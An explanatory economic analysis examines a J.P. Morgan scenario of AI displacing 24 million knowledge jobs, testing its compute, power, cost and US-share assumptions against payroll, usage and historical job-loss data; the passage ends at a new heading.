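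There might not be enough computing power by 2028. The note cites a forecast by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that by the end of that year the largest American AI data centres will have computing power equal to a little over 25 million Nvidia H100 chips. The bank calculates that hyperscalers and AI companies could own the equivalent of nearly 75 million if chip sales keep growing exponentially. But it estimates that only about a third of computing power now goes to work that could displace labour. At that share, even 75 million chips would provide only about 25 million for such work, less than half of what the scenario would need.

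AI companies could make up the difference by getting more work out of each chip. With 25 million GPUs, they could replace 24 million people if an hour of human work took about 4.4 hours of GPU time. That would be about four and a half times better than the bank's figure for early 2026. Models were improving quickly at the time. According to the note, the longest tasks Anthropic's best model could complete had more than doubled in length since December 2025. But a model may use more computing to finish a longer task, so this doesn't show that the same work took less computing than before. The scenario also runs into the early 2030s, so chips and models would have a few more years to improve.

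Electricity supply may be harder to increase than chip supply. Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, due to open in autumn 2027, will reportedly cost over $100 billion, hold the equivalent of more than 5 million H100s and use more power than the city of Los Angeles. It would take about eleven sites of that size to hold 57 million GPUs. The hyperscalers could pay for them with less than two years of their current capital spending if they built nothing else, but they would also need enough electricity to run them.

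According to the note, a new connection to the electricity grid takes three to five years. Companies can install their own generators, but suppliers such as GE Vernova and Caterpillar have a backlog of six to seven years. The bank expects these manufacturers to be reluctant to expand because they remember the fallout from the technology bust of the early 2000s. A data centre that joined the queue for the grid at the end of 2026 would get power between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. Most of the capacity behind the $2.9 trillion estimate must therefore already be in the queue or have another source of power.

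*Smothering Heights* (Cembalest, 2026) also lists American power constraints among the medium-term risks to the boom, and J.P. Morgan Wealth Management adds local resistance to new data centres. Existing data centres could charge more during a shortage of computing power, so not every investor would be hurt, but AI would become less attractive as a replacement for employees. If AI companies charged $80,000 a year instead of $50,000 to do the work of a $100,000 employee, the employer's saving would fall from $50,000 to $20,000, and many employers might decide that reorganising wasn't worth the trouble.

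## The American share and the comparison with past job losses

J.P. Morgan Wealth Management also considers what would happen if two-thirds of the 24 million jobs were in the United States. The country would then lose about 16 million jobs over five years, or roughly 3 million a year. According to ANI's text on webindia123, the bank puts the yearly loss at about 2% of payrolls, more than four times the pace of manufacturing job losses in the 2000s. The bank adds that the pace would approach that of the Great Recession but last five years instead of two.

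Spread evenly over five years, 16 million lost jobs is 3.2 million a year. That is 2% of the about 160 million nonfarm payroll jobs the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts, so the percentage is right. The assumption that two-thirds of the 24 million displaced jobs would be American is much harder to justify.

### Why two-thirds?

Neither ANI nor Open Magazine reports why the bank chose two-thirds. The bank may simply have picked a round number to show American clients how large the losses could be.

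The United States attracts about 85% of venture capital for AI and machine learning, according to a JPMorgan outlook covered by Fortune (2026). But the companies this money funds may have customers anywhere. If a San Francisco startup sells software to an insurer in Munich, any displaced jobs will be in Munich.

Customer spending on technology is a closer guide. CompTIA, an information technology trade association, has put the American share of the world technology market at about a third. The American share of AI use may be smaller. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 found that about 22% of use of its Claude chatbot came from the United States, although one company's users may not be typical.

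American businesses don't seem to be far ahead in adoption either. In late 2025 about 18% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees did. The surveys cover firms of different sizes and ask about different periods, but they don't show a gap large enough to explain why two-thirds of the losses would be in the United States.

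The best argument for a high American share is that many of the world's best-paid office jobs are American. If AI costs about the same everywhere, employers save most by replacing highly paid staff, so American employers would have more to gain.

The bank's own figures don't support a two-thirds American share of knowledge workers' pay. They imply that Americans make up about 19% of the world's knowledge workers and earn about 15% of the wages. That wage share is probably too low, because the bank seems to value foreign office jobs at American rates. But for Americans to earn two-thirds of the total, the other 300 million or so workers, who include office workers in Germany and Japan as well as India, would have to average only $10,000 a year. If they averaged $30,000, the American share would be 40%.

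American employers can also dismiss people more easily than most European employers can. This matters less if companies cut jobs by leaving posts unfilled, since a French company can also decline to replace an accountant who retires. But Americans change jobs more often, so attrition could reduce staff numbers faster in the United States.

### What the assumption implies

The scenario's 16 million American job losses over five years would equal about 23% of the 71 million American knowledge jobs in J.P. Morgan Private Bank's 2025 count. The other 8 million losses would affect under 3% of the 300 million knowledge workers in other countries. An American knowledge job would therefore be more than eight times as likely to be displaced as a foreign one.

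A gap like that could last a year or two if American companies adopted AI first. It seems unlikely to last five, because companies in London and Toronto can buy the same software and often compete with American firms for the same clients.

The table shows how many jobs the United States would lose under different assumed shares of the 24 million lost worldwide. Only the last row uses the bank's assumption, and the others are calculations from its figures.

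| US share of displaced jobs | US jobs over five years | Yearly loss as a share of US payrolls | Share of US knowledge workers over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19%, the US share of knowledge workers | 4.6 million | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| One-third | 8 million | 1.0% | 11% |
| One-half | 12 million | 1.5% | 17% |
| Two-thirds | 16 million | 2.0% | 23% |

An American share of one-third seems easier to defend than two-thirds, given where companies spend money on technology. That would halve the American losses, but jobs would still disappear more than twice as fast as manufacturing jobs did in the 2000s.

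The two-thirds version would also require American employers to spend $800 billion a year to replace 16 million jobs, at $50,000 per job. If replacement were half of their AI spending, as in the worldwide scenario, their total AI spending would be $1.6 trillion a year, about 5% of the country's current yearly output.

People looking for work would notice the losses long before the number of American knowledge jobs had fallen by 23%. If a fifth of knowledge workers left their employers each year, about 14 million posts would open annually. To displace 3.2 million jobs a year through attrition alone, employers would have to leave nearly one in four of those posts unfilled. J.P. Morgan Wealth Management's *Is AI taking jobs?* (2026) reported slower hiring in desk-based roles in August, but no mass unemployment.

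### The two historical comparisons

The BLS payroll data allow a check on both comparisons.

| Episode | Jobs lost per year | Share of all US payrolls per year | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, 2000–2009 | 0.58 million | 0.44% | 10 years |
| All payrolls, January 2008 to February 2010 | 4.2 million | 3.0% | About 2 years |
| Scenario with two-thirds of losses in the US | 3.2 million | 2.0% | 5 years |

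American manufacturers employed about 17.3 million people at the start of 2000 and 11.5 million at the end of 2009. The loss of 5.8 million jobs averaged 0.44% of total payrolls a year. The scenario's rate of 2% a year is about 4.5 times that, so the bank's claim of "more than four times" is correct. Measured in number of jobs, the scenario's annual losses are about 5.5 times as large. This ratio is higher because total payrolls have grown since then.

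The scenario matches the Great Recession less closely. Payrolls fell by about 8.7 million in 25 months during the recession, or 3% a year, so the scenario's pace of 2% a year is only two-thirds as fast. But its total would be larger, because five years at that pace would displace jobs equal to 10% of payrolls, compared with the 6.3% lost in the recession.

The decline in manufacturing jobs overlapped with the recession. Manufacturing lost 5.8 million jobs over ten years, including about 2.3 million in 2008 and 2009, so the recession raises the average annual loss. During the previous eight years, manufacturing lost about 440,000 jobs a year.

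Each year, a knowledge worker's risk of losing their job would be only about a quarter higher than a factory worker's was, even though the national loss would be more than four times as large. Factories lost a third of their jobs over the decade, or about 4% of the remaining jobs each year, while the scenario would remove about 5% of the remaining American knowledge jobs each year. The national loss is larger mainly because there are about four times as many knowledge workers as there were factory workers in 2000.

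American farm employment fell from around 10 million in 1930 to 3.5 million in 1970, according to J.P. Morgan Private Bank's 2025 note. That is a loss of about 2.6% of the remaining jobs each year, roughly half the scenario's pace, and families had a generation to adjust.

### Comparing net losses with gross ones

More seriously, both comparisons set net payroll losses against a gross figure. The scenario's total includes every job that AI replaces, even jobs that were never filled, and doesn't subtract any new jobs.

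BLS also publishes gross figures for private employers, which show how different the two measures are. In the first quarter of 2009, workplaces that shrank or closed shed about 8.5 million jobs, while workplaces that grew or opened added nearly 6 million, for a net loss of about 2.7 million. Even in ordinary years, shrinking and closing workplaces shed around 7 million jobs a quarter.

The scenario would displace 800,000 American jobs a quarter, about a ninth of ordinary gross job losses. This comparison is too reassuring. It makes the scenario look much less like a depression, but much of the ordinary loss is temporary, as when a restaurant closes and another opens down the street. A company that uses AI to prepare invoices probably won't need an invoice clerk again.

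Unfilled posts are another difference between the scenario and BLS data. If a company with 100 analysts had planned to grow to 110 but buys AI and stays at 100, the ten unfilled jobs could count as displaced in the scenario, but BLS would record no loss.

If American payrolls would have grown by 1.5 million a year without AI, displacing 3.2 million jobs a year and creating none would make them fall by 1.7 million a year, or about 1%. If companies used their savings to create half as many jobs as they displaced, payrolls would fall by only about 100,000 a year. Neither decline would look like the Great Recession in the payroll data, but in both cases many people would be doing different work or looking for work.

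The manufacturing figure is net of new factory jobs but not of new jobs elsewhere, such as in hospitals and restaurants. Total American payrolls ended the 2000s within about 1% of where they began, even though manufacturing had lost a third of its jobs. Manufacturing is a fairer comparison than the recession because the scenario also follows losses in one part of the economy.

The causes differ too. In a recession, companies cut jobs because customers spend less, and they hire again when spending recovers. American payrolls, for example, regained their January 2008 level in May 2014. In the scenario, companies can cut jobs while their sales grow, so a recovery in spending would not necessarily bring the same jobs back. J.P. Morgan Private Bank argued in 2025 that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had ample room to cut interest rates to support demand. Lower rates could help displaced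 workers find jobs in industries such as housebuilding, but they would do little to make employers choose people over cheaper software.

### What the China shock did to places

The bank says the bigger risk is that displacement might be concentrated in particular occupations or regions. The clearest evidence of this is the "China shock", the rapid growth of Chinese exports that hit American manufacturers in the 1990s and 2000s.

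*The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) divided the country into 722 commuting zones, areas within which people typically live and work. It compared zones whose industries faced strong Chinese competition with zones whose industries faced less. Changes in American demand might also have raised imports, so the study used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the effect of China's growing capacity.

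The economists found that the zones more exposed to Chinese competition lost more manufacturing jobs and had higher unemployment, lower wages and more people who had stopped looking for work. They attributed about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to that competition.

*Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) estimated that Chinese competition reduced US employment by 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including the effects on suppliers and other local businesses. Like the scenario, this estimate compares employment with what it would otherwise have been.

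The China shock eliminated at most 200,000 jobs a year, less than a tenth of the rate of American losses in the scenario. Those losses were concentrated in towns that depended on industries such as furniture and clothing. If they had been spread evenly across the country, most places would barely have been affected. When a town's main factory closes, hundreds of people with similar skills look for work at once, just as local shops lose their customers and house prices fall.

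In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that the damage from Chinese import competition to local employment rates and incomes was still visible in 2019, nine years after the growth in that competition had levelled off. Economists had once expected people to move away from the affected areas, or into other industries, fairly quickly. Among people born in the United States, only those aged 25 to 39 left in noticeable numbers.

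Some places did recover, but this often did little for the people who had lost their jobs. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), which tracks individual workers, finds that total employment in the exposed areas more than recovered after 2010, mainly because young adults and immigrants took new jobs in services such as health care and education. Few former factory workers moved into those jobs. National employment could likewise recover after AI displacement while many of the displaced workers remained worse off.

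Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2024) view the national effect more favourably. *The China Shock Revisited* found that Chinese competition moved jobs from manufacturing to services and from the middle of the country to the coasts. Areas with many educated workers gained service jobs, while areas with fewer had little to replace the lost factory work. Both groups of economists find large differences between places, though they disagree about the national total.

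In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues found that districts more exposed to Chinese imports also became more politically polarised. Job displacement by AI could produce a similar reaction, and the bank has warned that public opposition may slow AI adoption.

### How office work differs

Knowledge workers have advantages that factory workers lacked. Many live in large cities with a wide range of employers, and many have degrees. The 2021 study of the China shock found less damage in places with more college graduates and a less specialised economy. An earlier study of individual workers, *Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2014), found that high earners lost less income than low earners because they were better at moving to new employers, often outside manufacturing.

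But those high earners could move to industries that didn't compete with Chinese imports, while AI can affect the same occupation in every industry at once. An accountant at a furniture company could once take a similar job at a hospital. If hospitals are also buying accounting software and hiring fewer accountants, changing employers or cities won't help much. The accountant may need a different occupation, which could mean retraining and starting again at lower pay.

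The losses would also fall in different places. Muro, Methkupally and Kinder (2025) of the Brookings Institution found that exposure to generative AI was especially high in cities such as San Jose, San Francisco, New York and Washington. These cities have more alternative jobs than a furniture town, but many of their other jobs depend on well-paid office workers. Moretti (2010), in *Local Multipliers*, estimated that each new manufacturing job in an American city created about 1.6 jobs in local services, and that skilled jobs created more. If this also works in reverse, the loss of analyst jobs could lead to job losses in restaurants and shops.

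Averages for knowledge workers also hide a more vulnerable group. In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (2026), Manning, Aguirre and colleagues combined AI exposure with measures of workers' savings, age, transferable skills and local job opportunities. Most highly exposed workers were relatively well placed to adapt, but about 6.1 million were not. Many of these worked in clerical and administrative jobs, and about 86% were women. In the ability to adapt to losing a job, a secretary in a small city may be closer to a displaced factory worker than to a programmer in San Francisco.

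If companies mostly leave posts unfilled, much of the harm would fall on new graduates. They can move more easily than a 50-year-old with a mortgage, but a poor start can hold back their pay for years. In *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession initially earned about 9% less than they otherwise would have. They took around ten years to catch up, partly by moving to better employers, which would be harder if employers left posts unfilled for five years.

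## How much work AI does now, and at what cost

J.P. Morgan Wealth Management thinks AI is more likely to change jobs than to eliminate them because a job is a bundle of tasks, and AI can so far handle only some of them. ANI's text in Free Press Journal gives two figures in support: AI assists with 6% of American work hours, while two-thirds of tasks may be "theoretically exposed" to it. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of hours in which people use AI and the second is a share of tasks on which AI might help.

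### Where the 6% comes from

ANI doesn't name a study for either number. The 6% very probably comes from Harvard's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, in which economists at Harvard, Vanderbilt University and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis report a regular survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. One of its measures has almost the same name as the bank's, "work hours assisted", and was 6.3% in May 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). Another part of the bank has used the same group's research. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Is AI really driving an increase in layoffs* cites St. Louis Fed researchers for an estimate of 2% to 8% of work hours.

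In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming explain that they ask people who used generative AI for their job in the previous week how many days they used it and how long they actively used it on those days. The choices are less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. People who didn't use it for work that week count as zero. The bands are wide, so someone who uses AI for 15 minutes to an hour every workday could be using it for anywhere from 3% to 12.5% of a 40-hour week.

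"Assisted" therefore means that a person was using the tool. An hour spent trying to get a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet counts even if the spreadsheet is no better afterward. An AI agent that processes invoices overnight adds only the few minutes someone spends giving it instructions. If a company replaces its invoice clerk with software, the clerk's hours disappear from the survey altogether. The 6% is a reasonable measure of how much people use AI at work, but it doesn't measure how much work AI does in their place.

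The survey also asks users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. In August 2026, their answers added up to 2.1% of all work hours, while hours worked with AI made up 5.3%. An hour of work with AI therefore seems to replace about an hour and 24 minutes without it. About 40% of workers used AI for their jobs, so the average user spent roughly five hours of a 40-hour week with it and saved about two. Users guessed these figures themselves and may not have counted the time colleagues spend correcting the results.

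A 2.1% saving in working time across about 160 million American payroll jobs equals the working time of 3.4 million people. That is about the number of jobs the United States would lose each year if two-thirds of the scenario's displacement happened there. But the saving is made up of two hours a week from each of tens of millions of people at different employers, so it is hard to turn into unfilled posts.

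The August figures were lower than those for May, when 45.2% of workers used AI. The share of workers using AI is now back to about its November 2025 level. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog had described use, assisted hours and time savings as rising steadily, but its data ended before August. Summer holidays could explain the drop in assisted hours, though they explain the drop in users less well. One survey isn't enough to show that adoption has stalled, but the bank's 6% already looks slightly high.

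### What two-thirds of tasks could mean

The two-thirds figure is harder to trace. The best-known study of this kind is *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, which first appeared in 2023. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time needed for each task in American occupations without lowering its quality. In the study's early version, about 15% of tasks met that standard with a language model alone, and 47% to 56% did once companies had built software around the model.

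Two-thirds is above that range, so the bank may have weighted the tasks differently or used newer ratings. It may also have used another study, possibly one from 2023 in which Goldman Sachs economists estimated that about two-thirds of American jobs were exposed to some degree of automation by AI. That is a much weaker claim than one about two-thirds of tasks, because a job counts as exposed even if AI can do only a small part of it.

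Even if two-thirds of tasks are exposed to AI, AI could not necessarily do two-thirds of the work. If all tasks took equal time without AI, and AI halved the time for each exposed task, workers would save a third of their hours. The reported saving of 2.1% is better compared with this possible saving of about 33% than with two-thirds, but the gap is still very large.

The gap also exists in the occupations that use AI most. J.P. Morgan Asset Management compares the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues with Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. In computing and mathematical jobs, people could use AI with supporting software for 94% of tasks, but they use Claude for only 33%. In business and management, the theoretical share is near 90% and the observed share is 10% to 25%. Anthropic's data leave out people who use other companies' models, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller.

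A task can also show up in Claude's records even if only a minority of the people who do it use AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* by asking workers which of their tasks they use AI for. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". At least a fifth of workers use AI on more than 40% of their job tasks, but at least half use it on fewer than 3%, according to Equitable Growth's column about the study, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

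An earlier version of the paper found that exposure scores explained only about half of the variation in use between workers. Two people doing nearly the same job often differ in whether they use AI at all. Some of this difference should therefore shrink as reluctant workers copy their colleagues, even if the models don't improve. But it also makes a high exposure score a poor guide to how soon an employer could do without someone.

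### Helping a person and replacing a step

Anthropic distinguishes between people who work through a task with Claude and people who hand it over. Collaboration made up 52% of conversations on Claude's website and apps, according to reports from early 2026 that J.P. Morgan Asset Management cites. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 found that businesses that build Claude into their own software mostly hand tasks over. About 77% of this use was automation, in which Claude did the task with little human involvement.

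We can't tell from either pattern whether a job disappeared. An analyst who tells Claude to write a formula has automated a step but still has a job. A lawyer who works closely with Claude to draft contracts may finish so many that the firm doesn't hire a second lawyer. Still, the business figure matters more for the scenario, because companies can remove a step from everyone's work only by building AI into their systems.

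J.P. Morgan Private Bank reports that AI agents at C.H. Robinson, an American freight company, produce price quotes in 30 seconds that used to take an employee 15 minutes. The company's head count has fallen by about 10% a year since 2022. AI can't be responsible for all of that, since the decline began before companies had agents of this kind and while demand for freight was weak. But displacement would look like this in practice, with software taking over a frequent, standard step while the company gradually employs fewer people.

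About 20% of American firms told the Census Bureau in May 2026 that they used AI. The share of workers who say they use it is twice as high, partly because the Census Bureau counts a five-person firm the same as a five-thousand-person one, and partly because employees adopt AI without waiting for their employers. J.P. Morgan Asset Management cites a Microsoft survey in which 78% of AI users brought their own tools to work. It also cites McKinsey research from late 2025, which found that about two-thirds of businesses using AI had made no operational changes and only about one in five had built new workflows around it.

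The table shows how far apart the measures of AI's reach are.

| What the figure counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that report using AI | about 20% | May 2026 |
| US workers who use generative AI for their job | 40.5% | August 2026 |
| US work hours in which people actively use it | 5.3% | August 2026 |
| US work hours that users say it saves | 2.1% | August 2026 |
| Computing tasks that show up in work with Claude | 33% | February 2026 |
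| Computing tasks that AI could theoretically reach | 94% | Ratings published in 2024 |

### A job with 60% of its tasks automated

In a made-up example, an insurance claims handler works 40 hours a week on ten tasks. AI can do six of them, but the handler still has to check the results.

| Task | Hours a week now | Hours a week with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Registering claims | 3 | 0.5 |
| Checking documents | 5 | 2 |
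| Looking up policy terms | 3 | 0.5 |
| Summarising files | 3 | 1 |
| Drafting letters | 4 | 1.5 |
| Updating records | 2 | 0.5 |
| Talking to claimants | 7 | 7 |
| Investigating suspicious claims | 5 | 5 |
| Negotiating settlements | 5 | 5 |
| Approving payments | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **40** | **26** |

AI has automated 60% of the tasks, but those tasks took up only half of the work week, and checking the AI's output uses some of the time saved. The net saving is 14 hours a week, or 35%.

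If the insurer has only one claims handler, it can't cut the job, because someone still has to speak to claimants and approve payments. The handler will probably take on other work or deal with difficult claims more carefully. With two handlers, the insurer saves 28 hours, which is still less than one person's week. With three, it saves 42 hours, so two people can just about cover what's left.

A team of 20 would save 280 hours a week, the equivalent of seven full-time posts. The company might keep one or two of those posts to cover holidays and busy periods, but it could manage with about 15 people. If 15% of the team left each year and the company hired nobody, the team would shrink to that size in about two years without any dismissals. The remaining handlers would have the same job, with AI doing much of the work on six of their ten tasks, so a survey of them would show that jobs had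 changed but not that any had been lost.

The bank's argument that jobs are bundles of tasks is therefore much stronger for small teams than for large ones. J.P. Morgan Wealth Management itself acknowledged this in August when it wrote about "role consolidation", in which one person with AI tools does work that used to take more people. It thought this was most plausible in back offices and jobs that involve a lot of coordination.

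Extra demand could save the jobs. Going from 20 handlers to 13 is the same reduction that cash machines brought to the average American bank branch, and banks made up for it by opening more branches. But an insurer would need 54% more claims to keep all 20 handlers busy, and handling claims more cheaply won't bring that many in. It could attract customers from other insurers, but then some of the job losses would fall on those insurers' claims teams.

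Software companies may be in a better position. At Google, AI generates roughly 75% of new code, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management. Programmers also review code, decide what to build and work out why systems fail. Cheaper code may also lead companies to commission software they couldn't afford before.

The scenario displaces about 6.5% of the world's knowledge workers over five years, which doesn't require AI to do most of anyone's job. If employers turned all the time AI saved into unfilled posts, AI would have to save only 6.5% of knowledge workers' hours. If they turned a third of that time into unfilled posts, AI would have to save about 20%. That is far more than the 2.1% it saves across all American workers today, but well below the theoretical one-third. The small share of work that AI does now is therefore weaker evidence against the scenario than the bank's comparison of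 6% with two-thirds suggests.

### The price of a chip and the price of a person

In its spring 2026 note, J.P. Morgan Private Bank reasoned that AI could not yet replace knowledge workers on a large scale, because employers would otherwise have already switched from $50-an-hour employees to $2.50-an-hour GPUs.

The bank bases the $50 an hour on a $75,000 salary. At 2,080 paid hours a year, that salary is about $36 an hour, so the bank presumably added benefits or counted only hours actually worked. Using $36 would reduce the ratio from 20 to 1 to about 14 to 1, which doesn't change the argument much.

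The comparison has some merit. Cloud companies were short of computing capacity through much of 2026, and if a chip that rents for $2.50 could reliably do $50 of work, employers should have bid the rent far higher. But a low price can also reflect low production costs. A pocket calculator does arithmetic that companies once paid clerks to do, and it sells for a few dollars because it is cheap to make. As chip supply grows, rents could stay low even if the chips do more valuable work.

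An hour of chip time is also hard to compare with an hour of someone's work, because a large model runs on several chips at once and those chips serve many customers at the same time. Most employers pay a software company for a subscription or for the amount of text a model processes, rather than renting chips themselves, and that price has to cover the company's staff, research and profit.

The argument's main weakness is its reliance on employers switching to AI quickly, since the bank gives reasons in the same note why they wouldn't. Reorganising data and work takes time, and nobody is sure who is liable when an AI agent gives a client bad investment advice. Accountants must sign financial results and lawyers must stand behind their advice, whoever or whatever produced the first draft. If these obstacles matter as much as the bank thinks, a lack of replacement in early 2026 is weak evidence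 about what the models could do.

### Tests on whole pieces of work

The note also relied on tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's latest model, succeeded 80% of the time on two-hour tasks but only 50% on 12-hour tasks. Companies that need reliable results could therefore trust it only with fairly short tasks.

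Those results are out of date. The length of task that models can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management, which cites METR's work up to August 2026. If the length they can complete with 80% reliability grew at the same pace, it would have risen from two hours in early 2026 to about 16 hours by November. This applies mainly to software, and the asset manager notes that models can complete only much shorter tasks in other fields.

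A success rate also doesn't show how much work employees have to do when AI fails. Suppose AI writes a ten-page report and gets two pages wrong. The employee who receives it doesn't know which two, and may have to check all ten. If checking takes nearly as long as writing, the company saves little, even though most of the report is good.

Routine work is often easier to check. A claims handler can compare a policy number with the original document in seconds, so an insurer may save time even with a model that makes mistakes fairly often.

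J.P. Morgan Asset Management questions whether an agent good enough to do a person's work reliably would still be cost-effective after paying for computing and organisational overhead.

### Does AI cost half as much?

Reliability affects cost because somebody has to deal with the failures. Suppose a task costs $100 when an employee does it. AI tries it first, then an employee checks the result and redoes the whole task if it is wrong. The table shows the employer's average cost under different invented assumptions.

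| Price of AI per task | Cost of checking | AI's success rate | Total cost to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $20 | 50% | $75 |
| $5 | $20 | 80% | $45 |
| $50 | $20 | 80% | $90 |
| $50 | $10 | 95% | $65 |

If AI fails half the time, the total cost can't fall below $50, even if the AI and the checking are free, because the employee still does half the tasks. At an 80% success rate, cheap AI lowers the total to $45. But the bank's cost ratio of one half includes only what the company pays for AI. At that price and the same 80% success rate, the employer saves $10, and few managers would reorganise a department to save 10%.

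To replace people on the scale the bank describes, employers would need AI that either costs well under half as much as the employee or makes very few mistakes. The scenario's ratio of AI cost to employee cost seems too high for routine work that is easy to check. It may be too low for complicated work, once the company has paid for every attempt and the supporting software. At a lower ratio, the same spending would displace more jobs.

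Computing costs alone probably don't rule out a ratio of one half. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, says an agent working through a problem needs 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using the same model. If the computing for one person's ordinary chatbot use cost $240 a year, an agent's would cost $3,600 to $24,000. Even the higher figure is less than half the $50,000 a year the scenario allows for each replaced job.

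AI agents can still cost companies more than they expect. Uber gave its engineers AI coding agents and had used up its 2026 budget for the agents by April, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management. In July, JPMorgan Chase said on an earnings call that it was advising its employees to think twice about their AI use, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026).

Most companies spend far too little on AI to be replacing many people with it. Finance chiefs surveyed by Duke University and two regional Federal Reserve banks expected to spend about $2,000 per employee in 2026, which is roughly 50% more than the year before and enough for a good set of tools. In the scenario, companies spend $2.4 trillion a year, or about $6,500 for each of the world's roughly 370 million knowledge workers, including those in countries with much lower salaries.

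Companies also have to pay for the changes that make AI useful. Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang found in 2002 that each dollar companies invested in computer hardware came with close to nine dollars of other investment, such as training and reorganisation. If AI followed the same pattern, a company that bought $25,000 of AI systems to replace one employee would spend another $225,000 on such changes. Spread over five years, the total would be $50,000 a year, half the cost of a $100,000 employee. But the company would pay much of that before it had saved any wages, and the cost would fall sharply once the new system was working. An employer that looked only at the first two years might therefore keep hiring.

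## What payroll and vacancy records show about hiring and layoffs

Employers could cut all 24 million jobs in the scenario without laying anyone off, because so many office workers leave their jobs each year. In American finance and insurance, an average of 1.3% of employees quit each month in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual average quits rates by industry and region, not seasonally adjusted*. At that rate, a firm of 1,000 people that stopped hiring would have about 855 employees after one year and 456 after five. Retirements, which the bureau counts separately, would shrink it a little faster.

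The firm could lose jobs at the scenario's global rate, 6.5% over five years, without anything close to a hiring freeze. It would leave about 13 posts a year unfilled, or roughly one in every 12 that came open. The table gives the same calculation for other industries, and for a 23% loss, which is the share of American knowledge jobs that would go if two-thirds of the displacement happened in the United States.

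| Industry | Monthly quit rate, 2025 | Staff left of 1,000 after five years without hiring | Leavers not replaced if 6.5% of jobs go | Leavers not replaced if 23% of jobs go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and business services | 2.3% | 248 | 5% | 19% |
| Finance and insurance | 1.3% | 456 | 9% | 33% |
| Government | 0.8% | 618 | 14% | 54% |

Reduced hiring mostly affects new entrants. Suppose the finance firm normally fills 150 vacancies a year, 40 of them with new graduates. If it leaves 13 of those 40 posts unfilled, its workforce shrinks by 1.3%, but its graduate hiring falls by a third. To lose 23% of its jobs over five years, it would have to leave about 46 posts unfilled each year, which is more than its 40 graduate openings.

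Attrition also gives employers little control over which workers leave. The people who quit may be the ones who negotiate with clients, while those who process invoices stay. And when many employers cut hiring at once, fewer people have another job to leave for. In professional and business services, the monthly quit rate fell from 3.3% in 2022 to 2.3% in 2025. An employer that wants to cut jobs quickly may therefore turn to layoffs.

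### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million employees. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of its client firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, and compared how employment in each group had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

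Payroll records show no widespread displacement. Employment at the firms studied rose by about 6% overall and by 4% in the most AI-exposed of five groups of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who had exposed jobs in November 2022, there are now 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would be if those jobs had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

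Much of the press coverage and J.P. Morgan Asset Management's own note on layoffs give the gap as 13%. That figure comes from the first version of the study, which used a different method. By the current method, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, which supports the bank's claim about unfilled roles. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen since 2022, at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. If companies had been dismissing young programmers and customer service agents in large numbers, that rate should have risen.

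The type of AI use also seems to matter. Using Anthropic's records, the economists found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but not in the same way in occupations where people mostly collaborate with it. Higher interest rates alone wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

Still, the shortfall is far smaller than the job losses in the scenario. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them had jobs in the two most exposed groups. The shortfall is therefore at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample over more than three and a half years, or about 0.3% a year. In the scenario, AI would displace jobs equal to between 0.6% and 2% of American payrolls a year, depending on the American share of the losses. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, displacement would have to speed up considerably to match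 the scenario.

The gap has not started widening faster yet. It widened by nearly half a percentage point a month up to July 2025 and by a little over a third of a point a month in the following 11 months, although AI models improved greatly over that time.

The ADP firms also don't represent the whole country, because they are larger than average and have more workers in exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell 13 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth at the ADP firms. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, it fell only about 2 points behind, which could be due to chance. Most of the difference between the two sources comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where many knowledge workers work, the two sources nearly match, with gaps of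 23 and 21 points.

### Fewer hires in other records

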